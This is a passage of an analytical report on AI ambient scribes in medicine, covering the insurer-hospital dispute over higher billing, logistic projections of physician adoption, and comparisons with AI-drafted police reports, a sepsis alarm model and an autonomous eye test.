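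Scribes can't have caused all of this. Most of the six years came before the tools were widespread, and in 2021 new rules based the billing level on medical decision-making or total time instead of the details of the history and examination. Trilliant's study had no comparison group, but an earlier Trilliant study offers a rough substitute. Across physicians' offices, the share of established-patient visits billed at Level 4 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. That increase is nearly as large as the smallest ones at the systems with scribes, although it leaves out Level 5 and the final year.

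Trilliant concludes that physicians had probably been undercoding, and a researcher there says the same in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*. It also argues that fraud is unlikely because it would take a conspiracy across unrelated systems. That doesn't follow, because one vendor could raise bills at all its customers, without any agreement among them, by adjusting its product to mention every condition.

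The insurers base their case mainly on hospital stays. Wennberg and colleagues, who work with the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers' data company, Blue Health Intelligence, analysed admissions between April 2022 and March 2025. Hospitals earn more for an admission if the patient has certain secondary diagnoses. The share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest.

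The clearest example was in maternity care. In the hospitals where the diagnosis of anaemia from blood loss grew fastest, the share of maternity admissions coded with it rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, but the share of patients who had a transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. At one health system, the diagnosis rose from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years. An insurer audited cases there and found that fewer than 20% met established criteria.

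That audit is the best evidence of overcoding in the dispute, although the insurer conducted it and chose an extreme outlier. The wider pattern is harder to interpret. The fast-growing hospitals started well below the others, which coded this anaemia in 7.9% of maternity admissions, so some of the rise may be catching up. But that can't explain why they then overtook the others by about four percentage points. Transfusions are also an imperfect test, because doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron.

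More importantly, none of this shows that scribes caused the increases. Wennberg and colleagues don't compare hospitals that used AI with hospitals that didn't. They point out that the increases happened while hospitals were adopting both scribes and separate software that searches the whole record for billable diagnoses. A scribe listening to a conversation has no particular advantage in finding anaemia, which shows up in a blood test.

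The same distinction applies to the larger sums. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* extrapolates to about $2.3 billion of extra spending nationally that "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding. Skila AI wrongly described this as money that hospitals spent, and wrongly attributed it to AI scribes. In September 2026 the association estimated that more complex coding had added $942 million to its member insurers' costs by the end of 2025 (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*). About 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*). The association says that a single laboratory value can be enough to produce such a diagnosis. Software that searches records is better suited to finding such a value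 than a scribe is.

Hospitals reject the accusation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls it unsubstantiated and attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses between 2019 and 2024 to sicker and more complex patients. Shawn Stack of HFMA, the association for hospital finance staff, said the insurers' study mistakes better documentation for aggressive coding. Coding intensity had been rising for years before AI scribes arrived. Trilliant cites an estimate that inpatient upcoding brought hospitals $14.6 billion in extra payments in 2019. It also points out that insurers have themselves used software to find more diagnoses, because Medicare pays private plans more for sicker members.

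### How insurers responded

The two sides agree on more in private than in public. *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (Peterson Health Technology Institute, 2026) describes a meeting the institute held in January 2026 with leaders from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. Caroline Pearson, the institute's executive director, told STAT News that participants found it "quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity" (Trang, 2026). She also told Axios that there was not yet good data for 2025, when adoption spread most widely. The participants agreed that bills had gone up, but that leaves open whether the higher bills were correct.

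By June 2026, nearly 70% of health plans in a PwC survey ranked hospitals' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three factors that would push up costs the next year (Olsen, 2026, *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher*). The survey measures what insurers believe, and they have a reason to blame these tools because they negotiate prices with hospitals. Companies that make billing tools say the billing system is at fault, not AI (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

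Pearson says insurers can pay the higher bills, downgrade expensive visits, or lower their rates for everyone. Many have started by downgrading visits. Advisory Board (2026), a research firm for hospital executives, reports that they look for clinicians who bill unusually many Level 4 and 5 visits and pay for one level lower, about $50 less on average. If the $50 is per visit, downgrading about 61 visits a year, a little over one a week, would cancel the $3,044 that UCSF's physicians gained.

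These responses could push more hospitals to buy scribes. A clinic with thin notes will find it harder to appeal a downgrade. If insurers cut rates for everyone because average bills have risen, a clinic that still undercodes will be paid less without ever having had the extra income. Digital Health Insights describes vendors shifting their sales pitch from saving time to generating revenue.

### What would settle the billing dispute?

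Claims data alone can't settle it, because a correct Level 4 bill and an inflated one look the same. Researchers would need recordings of visits with and without a scribe, and coders who assign a billing level from the recording without seeing the note or the bill. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Level the recordings support | Bills without a scribe | Bills with a scribe |
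|---|---|---|---|
| More complex care | Higher with a scribe | Match the recordings | Match the recordings |
| Better notes | Same with and without | Too low | Match the recordings |
| Inflated notes | Same with and without | Match the recordings | Too high |

More than one explanation could be partly true, and this design would show how much each contributes. Clinicians should get the scribe in random order, as they did at UW Health, so that differences between clinicians and their patients don't distort the comparison. Patients in the comparison group would also have to agree to be recorded, even though the recording wouldn't be used for their notes. Tracking tests, prescriptions and later visits would help show whether a diagnosis added to the bill changed the patient's care.

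Even a result that cleared the hospitals would leave the question of price open. GAO points out that scribes could raise health spending just by recording more of what happens in visits, and insurers, employers, patients and taxpayers would pay the difference. Insurers agreed to today's rates when many visits were undercoded, so they could reasonably ask for lower rates if every bill became accurate.

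Scribes record every visit, and Trilliant argues that these recordings already provide the evidence to check the bills, but they are kept only for a short time. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied deletes its audio and transcripts after 30 days, and an insurer's audit can come months after a visit. For most bills from 2024 and 2025, auditors will have only the signed note, which is the document in dispute.

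## What does this suggest about forecasting AI in other high-stakes work?

AI can enter high-stakes work very quickly if it drafts text for a professional to sign, needs no regulator's approval and runs inside software the buyer already has. Many ambient scribes met these conditions. An AI tool that drafts police reports also meets them, but appears to have spread more slowly, perhaps because it saved officers no time in a randomised trial. AI that makes decisions itself can face legal hurdles that scribes avoided, so the rapid spread of scribes is weak evidence of how soon it will arrive.

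### What did earlier forecasts say?

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, the business professors Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis wrote for the Brookings Institution that AI could have a large impact on health care but that there had been "little AI adoption" so far, according to BenefitsPRO's *Why is the health care industry slow in adopting artificial intelligence* (2022). They did not predict how long the delay would last, so the later spread of scribes doesn't refute their finding. But anyone who assumed that adoption would still be low in 2025 would have been badly wrong about hospital purchases.

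A later paper shows why the change was easy to miss. *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals* (Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis, 2025) put adoption in US hospitals at 27% based on survey answers about using AI for operations, 14% based on employees with AI skills, and 8% based on research publications. A hospital can buy a finished scribe from a vendor without hiring AI specialists or publishing anything, so the two lower measures would probably miss the purchase.

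The best-known prediction of slow adoption comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predicted that "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks". Their main evidence was a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave or fare in order to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still used decades-old statistical methods. They gave safety as a major reason, because nobody can test a complex model under every condition in which it will be used, and regulators such as the FDA often enforce caution.

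Two months later, 62.6% of Epic hospitals belonged to a health system that had installed a scribe or was installing one. If writing a medical note is a high-consequence task, these purchases clearly contradict the prediction. However, Narayanan and Kapoor define adoption by how much people use a technology, not by whether they have access to it. They note that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Similarly, scribes contributed to only a fifth of Vanderbilt's visit notes ten weeks after everyone eligible got access.

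Narayanan and Kapoor also don't seem to regard note-writing as a high-consequence task. In a follow-up on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they use the transcription of dictated notes as an example of how mundane most AI use is, even in risky professions. In a footnote, they add that even this use has risks, but that doctors should be exploring it.

This makes the prediction hard to test. If people call every tool that spreads quickly mundane, slow adoption in high-consequence work becomes true by definition. A fairer test would classify each task by how much harm an uncaught error could do, before looking at its adoption. A wrong medicine in a note can do serious harm, so note-writing should count as high-consequence. By this standard, the prediction was wrong about purchases and, in the data published so far, mostly right about the share of work.

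Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting slow adoption are more useful than their prediction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they list obstacles between a new AI ability and its economic effects, including the need to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation. All three were unusually small for scribes. Vendors sold finished products, doctors could use them on a phone without reorganising the clinic, and US device law mostly did not restrict them. A forecaster who had gone through this list in 2023 could have expected scribes to spread quickly.

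The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, made the opposite argument in mid-2025. Its essay *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace, not the most cautious. Earlier hospital AI needed long meetings, expensive contracts and staff training, but a doctor can start using a chatbot without asking anyone. The essay cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That is very hard to reconcile with the AMA's 2024 survey, in which, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, only about 12% used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. The two surveys must have used different questions or reached very different doctors.

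British GPs fit the AI Futures Project's account quite well, because many of them chose their own scribe before their practice bought one. But neither side's general theory would have predicted what happened in American hospitals, where the supposedly cautious institutions bought scribes within about two years and individual doctors held back.

### A projection from two surveys

Doctors' use of scribes is easier to project than hospitals' purchases, because Doximity asked about voice-based documentation tools twice. The share of physicians who used one was 20% in March and April 2025 and 29% about nine months later. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as they run out of new users. The simplest such curve is the logistic:

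$$p(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(a + rt)}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of physicians using the tool after $t$ months, $K$ is the ceiling that use eventually approaches, $r$ sets how fast it gets there and $a$ fixes the starting point. Rearranging the equation turns the curve into a straight line, which makes the calculation easy:

$$\ln\frac{p}{K - p} = a + rt$$

Suppose every physician will eventually use one, so the ceiling is 100%. The left-hand side is then ln(20/80) = −1.386 at the first survey and ln(29/71) = −0.895 at the second. It rose by 0.491 in nine months, or 0.0545 a month. At 50% use it equals ln(50/50) = 0, so it still has 0.895 to go:

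$$\frac{0.895}{0.0545} \approx 16 \text{ months}$$

Counting from January 2026, half of physicians would be using the tools in about May 2027.

Now suppose that 40% of physicians will never want one, so the ceiling is 60%. The two values become ln(20/40) = −0.693 and ln(29/31) = −0.067, a rise of 0.0696 a month. At 50% use the value is ln(50/10) = 1.609, so

$$\frac{1.609 + 0.067}{0.0696} \approx 24 \text{ months}$$

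which means January 2028. The date is later because use is already close to half of the ceiling, where growth is fastest, and would slow from then on.

There is some evidence about what share of clinicians will eventually use AI scribes. In Doximity's survey, 79% of physicians already used voice-based documentation or were interested in it. That estimate is probably too high, because saying yes to a survey is easier than changing how one works. At Vanderbilt, growth in active users had nearly levelled off when 43% of clinicians with access had used the scribe in the past month. That could be too low, since some of the reasons for not using it were temporary.

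| Ceiling | January 2027 | January 2028 | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44% | 60% | May 2027 |
| 79% | 43% | 56% | July 2027 |
| 60% | 41% | 50% | January 2028 |
| 43% | 37% | 41% | Never |

The projections for January 2027 are all within seven points of each other, and three of them are within three points. One more survey of this size could hardly distinguish between the top three ceilings, although their implied dates for reaching 50% differ by up to eight months.

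The two measurements are also imprecise. Doximity surveyed 3,151 physicians in total. If about half answered in each round, sampling error alone could put the true gain anywhere from about 6 to 12 percentage points. Assuming use could eventually reach 100%, a gain of 6 points would put the 50% mark about 27 months away, and a gain of 12 points would put it about 11 months away. The American Medical Association's survey shows slower growth. In its closest category, which covers billing codes, charts and visit notes, use rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in early 2026. With those figures, the same method puts the 50% mark at least 30 months away.

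Even if both measurements were perfect, two points couldn't show whether a logistic curve is the right choice, because a curve with two free parameters can always fit them exactly. A straight line also fits them, and it reaches 50% in 21 months. The two points also don't show whether the growth came from more doctors using the tools or from a different mix of doctors answering the second survey. Both surveys came before Epic released its own scribe in February 2026 and before it was clear how insurers would respond to higher bills. Epic's release could speed up growth, and the insurers' response could speed it up or slow it down.

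These dates refer to doctors, not visits. If half of doctors used a scribe, and each used it in about half of their visits, as Vanderbilt's active users seem to have done, scribes would draft about a quarter of notes.

### AI-drafted police reports

The closest comparison outside medicine is Draft One, which Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, launched in spring 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera. The officer enters the type of crime, how serious it was and whether there was an arrest, and a language model drafts the report. Axon says the officer must then review the draft, edit it and confirm its accuracy under oath. It also says the software can insert deliberate errors for the officer to correct, a safeguard the scribes described earlier don't appear to have.

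Draft One had a randomised trial much sooner than scribes did. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) assigned 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use the tool or to write reports as usual. They released the results in September 2024, about five months after the launch. Across 755 reports, officers with the tool took no less time. A separate comparison of 6,084 reports from a full year found the same.

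Axon had quoted an officer as saying that report-writing time fell by 82%. Manchester's reports took about 55 minutes on average before the trial, so an 82% cut would have saved about 45 minutes each. The trial was large enough to rule out a saving that large easily. It would probably have missed a saving of a few minutes, because Adams and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of ten minutes. They also calculated the sample size as if each report were independent, although the same officer wrote several, so the trial was somewhat less sensitive than they planned.

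Police departments' own figures look much better. According to the public broadcaster KQED, police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without. But officers there may have chosen the tool for simpler incidents, just as emergency physicians at Stanford chose the scribe for younger and less seriously ill patients.

Police officers, like doctors, were poor judges of the time they saved. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Ian Adams said about half of those who used the tool in Manchester believed it had saved them time. He warned police chiefs not to be surprised if staff love a tool whose time savings never appear in the data.

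The ACLU, a civil liberties group, describes a study in which 92 senior officers rated 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with AI. The officers had approved reports for an average of 22 years but couldn't tell which ones were drafted with AI. They rated the AI reports as less accurate, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, but there was no reliable difference in overall quality. The accuracy result is suggestive but not strong, because the officers scored five qualities. If the tests were independent, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by luck. The officers also approved both kinds of report at the same rate, so supervisors' approval wouldn't have filtered out the less accurate ones.

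To check an old draft, an auditor needs the recording, the draft and the final text, but police departments and hospitals often lack one of them. Police departments usually keep the video in criminal cases, but the digital rights group EFF found that Draft One leaves no record of whether the officer or the AI introduced an error. Hospitals may have logs of how clinicians edited a draft, but many delete the audio.

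Police seem to be adopting AI report-writing software more slowly than clinicians adopted scribes, although there is no national survey to confirm it. The Oklahoma City police were among the early users in the summer of 2024 (Murphy and O'Brien, *Cops are using AI to write reports*, 2024). Manchester dropped the software that year, according to the technology blog Techdirt. Anchorage dropped it after a three-month trial because reading the drafts cut into the time it saved, according to EFF. In September 2026, KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* still described the users in Michigan as a "small but growing number" of departments.

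Negative evidence didn't stop new departments from buying. Departments are short of officers, as Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) explains, and some chiefs fear being left behind. "We fell behind the curve," the police chief of Rialto, California, told his city council when he recommended a package of AI tools that included report writing, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*. Both departments that dropped Draft One had tested it on their own officers, so a published trial from another city may matter less to buyers than their own figures.

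The trial tested a version built on GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, so current drafts may need less editing. That could change the result only if editing took up most of the time, because an officer who reads every sentence carefully needs just as long to read a good draft.

British social workers began using similar tools in 2024 to record meetings with families and draft case notes. Case notes, like police reports, can influence serious decisions, such as whether a child stays at home. The person described in the note may be the only one who can spot a mistake and may have little power to get it corrected.

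### A sepsis alarm and an eye test

Some AI tools advise on decisions instead of drafting text. Epic's sepsis model, introduced in 2017, warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It had reached 170 hospitals and other providers by the time of its first prominent outside test, in 2021, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. It didn't need FDA review, and nobody monitored its performance across hospitals.

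Epic had reported 76% for the model, and the outside researchers found 63%. These percentages are evidently the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, so a coin toss would get 50%. Tech Brew's *Study* (2021) describes them as the share of sepsis cases the model identified, but that can't be right, because Narayanan and Kapoor report that it missed two-thirds of cases.

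The model did poorly partly because it had learned from information it shouldn't have had. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. When researchers restricted it to data from before any treatment or tests, its accuracy was no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

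Narayanan and Kapoor use the sepsis model to explain why adoption is slow in safety-critical work. But hospitals adopted it about four years before the 2021 test showed how badly it performed, so it is better evidence of slow validation than of slow adoption. Validation was also slow for the scribes, and in both cases the record system made the tool easy to add.

Autonomous diagnosis entered clinical practice very differently. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading the images. The company first had to test it on about 900 patients in primary care clinics. Clinics also needed a way to charge for it, and US doctors had no billing code for this kind of test until 2021. Scribes needed no new code because they help with visits that insurers already pay for. Eight years after its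 authorisation, the eye test is far less common than scribes are after three years.

Doctors' use of AI for diagnosis in general has also grown slowly. According to the AMA, the share using it to help with diagnosis rose by about one percentage point between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, the share using AI for anything, mostly administrative or low-risk tasks, rose from 38% to 66%, according to PBS's *AI in health care could save lives and money but not yet*.

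### What predicts fast uptake?

| Tool | Approval before sale | Who signs or decides | Who gains | When errors come to light | How it reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribes | None if they only draft notes | Clinician | Clinicians feel less exhausted, hospitals bill more | Often months later, after the audio is gone | Record system or phone app |
| Draft One police reports | None, but some prosecutors refuse the reports | Officer | Officers feel faster, but the trial found no saving | In court, if someone compares the report with the video | Body cameras |
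| Social work notes | None | Social worker | Social workers and councils, if they save time | When a family disputes the record | App, usually bought by the council |
| Epic sepsis model | None | Clinician | Patients, if the alarms are right | False alarms at once, missed cases rarely traced to the model | Record system |
| Autonomous eye test | FDA authorisation | No specialist reads the images | Clinics and patients who can't easily see a specialist | At a later eye examination | Separate product with a camera |

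Five tools are too few to work out how much each of these factors matters, especially since several of the factors tend to occur together. For example, a tool that lets a professional decide is also less likely to need approval. Some of the comparisons are still informative.

Scribes and Draft One are alike in most respects. Both can be sold without prior approval, both produce text that a professional signs, and both come from a company that already supplies the buyer or works with its software. They differ most in who benefits. Doctors who use scribes report less exhaustion, and a scribe can increase a hospital's income by more than it costs. A police department earns nothing from a longer report, so Draft One has to save enough time to justify its price. This probably explains much of the difference in uptake, although police departments are also smaller than health systems and depend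 on city councils for money.

Police reports also face an obstacle that medical notes don't, even after a department has bought the AI software. In the RTI International interview, Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, said that some prosecutors have said they won't take cases with AI-drafted reports, and others insist on knowing about the AI in advance. Insurers could play a similar role for scribes, but so far they have argued about how much to pay for the visits, not whether to accept the notes.

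The sepsis model and the scribes suggest that workplaces are much more likely to buy a tool from a supplier they already use, whether or not the tool works. Validation is a much weaker predictor of purchase. The eye test had a proper trial before sale but spread slowly, while Draft One had a negative trial within months and new departments still bought it. The legal requirement that produces good evidence also slows sales, so well-tested tools may often spread slowly.

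The visibility of a tool's errors probably affects how long hospitals keep a bad tool more than how quickly they buy it. Nurses notice false sepsis alarms during the same shift, but a wrong medicine in a signed note may go unnoticed for months. Hospitals are therefore more likely to stop using a scribe because doctors find it annoying than because it makes errors.

A forecaster could therefore ask who has to approve a new tool, who signs its output, whether its users feel better off within a month, and whether an existing supplier to the workplace can switch it on. By these standards, AI that drafts incident reports for care homes or summaries for insurance adjusters would probably spread quickly. AI that decides disability claims on its own would probably spread more slowly, because the law often gives claimants a right to appeal to a person.

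### Scribes are not a typical case

People study AI scribes because these tools spread so fast. Of the 16 uses of AI in the American Hospital Association's 2025 survey, ambient documentation was the most common. A forecaster who treats scribes as typical would overestimate how quickly AI usually spreads.

Journals rarely publish articles about AI tools that hospitals quietly abandon, so the published record is likely to be skewed toward successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hospitals try 20 new AI tools. After three years, two have reached 70% of hospitals, six have reached 25%, and twelve have reached 5%. The average is 17.5%. Someone who read only about the two successes would expect the next tool to reach 70%, four times the average.

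Narayanan and Kapoor's list has the opposite bias. They collected software that makes decisions about individuals, where law, appeals and public suspicion are strongest. The list leaves out drafting tools, so it gives a reasonable starting estimate for a tool that predicts reoffending but a poor one for a tool that writes up an interview.

A better estimate would start with a list of tools made before anyone knew which would succeed, such as every AI product that hospitals piloted in 2023. The AHA's survey is a partial substitute because it asks about all 16 uses, including unpopular ones. Police departments have no similar survey, which is one reason the comparison with Draft One relies on a handful of cities.

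### Drafting and deciding

The distinction between drafting and deciding is useful but not fixed. Epic's scribe already queues orders, and if a doctor approves them without reading them, the software is in practice deciding. A product can move from drafting to deciding through small updates, none of which looks like a new kind of AI.

Drafts also influence decisions made without the software. A colleague may prescribe based on the note, an insurer may pay a claim based on it, and a prosecutor may bring charges based on an AI-drafted report. A person formally makes each of these decisions, but may have no information other than the draft.

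Quinn also worries about officers having to remember an event later. He says one of the worst outcomes would be an officer who can't defend a report in court because the AI wrote it and the officer only signed it. Adams recommends that officers start with their own notes or spoken account, let the software put them in order, and then edit every sentence. The officer would do more of the thinking this way, but it would use up most of the time the software is supposed to save.

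### Four separate forecasts

"How fast will AI be adopted?" combines at least four questions with different answers: how many organisations will buy it, how many of their staff will use it, how much of the work it will do, and when people will stop reviewing its output. For an organisation's staff as a whole, the first three are related:

$$\text{share of work} = \text{share with access} \times \text{share who use it} \times \text{share of their work}$$

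At Vanderbilt, all eligible clinicians had access, about 43% used the scribe in a given month, and those who did used it for roughly 47% of their notes:

$$1.00 \times 0.43 \times 0.47 \approx 0.20$$

Small errors in each factor compound. If 90% of workers have access to a tool, half of those use it, and they use it for half of their work, the tool is used for 22.5% of all work. If each of these estimates is ten points too low, the true figure is 36%. A forecaster who estimates each factor separately can see which one affects the result most and whether there is any data on it.

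**Purchase** is the easiest to forecast and moves fastest. Three-quarters of hospitals had bought AI scribes about two years after the first large pilots. Useful early signs are a regulator's decision that the tool isn't a device, a listing in the main software supplier's marketplace, and the supplier's release of its own version. Announcements by rival organisations also matter, as the Rialto police chief's remark suggests.

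Use of an AI tool depends on whether workers feel better off soon after they start. The number who have ever tried it is a poor guide to use. Better guides are the number still using it after six months, contract renewals, and repeated surveys that ask similar people the same question. Cancellations like those in Manchester and Anchorage are especially informative, because vendors rarely announce them.

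The **share of work** done with AI changes more slowly, because it depends on difficult cases such as noisy rooms, several speakers or patients with many problems. The best indicator would be regularly published figures on the share of notes or reports that began as AI drafts. Hospitals and police departments could count this from their own systems, but few publish it.

**Removal of human review** is the hardest to forecast because it can happen in two ways. Law and payment rules are obstacles to formal removal. Medicare requires the responsible clinician to sign the note, and Britain's MHRA would treat a scribe that files its own notes as a medical device. Signs of a formal change would include a regulator approving unsigned notes, an insurer agreeing to pay for them, or a vendor accepting liability for errors the clinician didn't catch, but none of these seems close.

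People can stop reviewing drafts without any change in the rules, and sign text they haven't read. Early signs would be reviewers spending less time on drafts that are no more accurate than before, and managers scheduling more patients or calls on the assumption that the paperwork takes no time.
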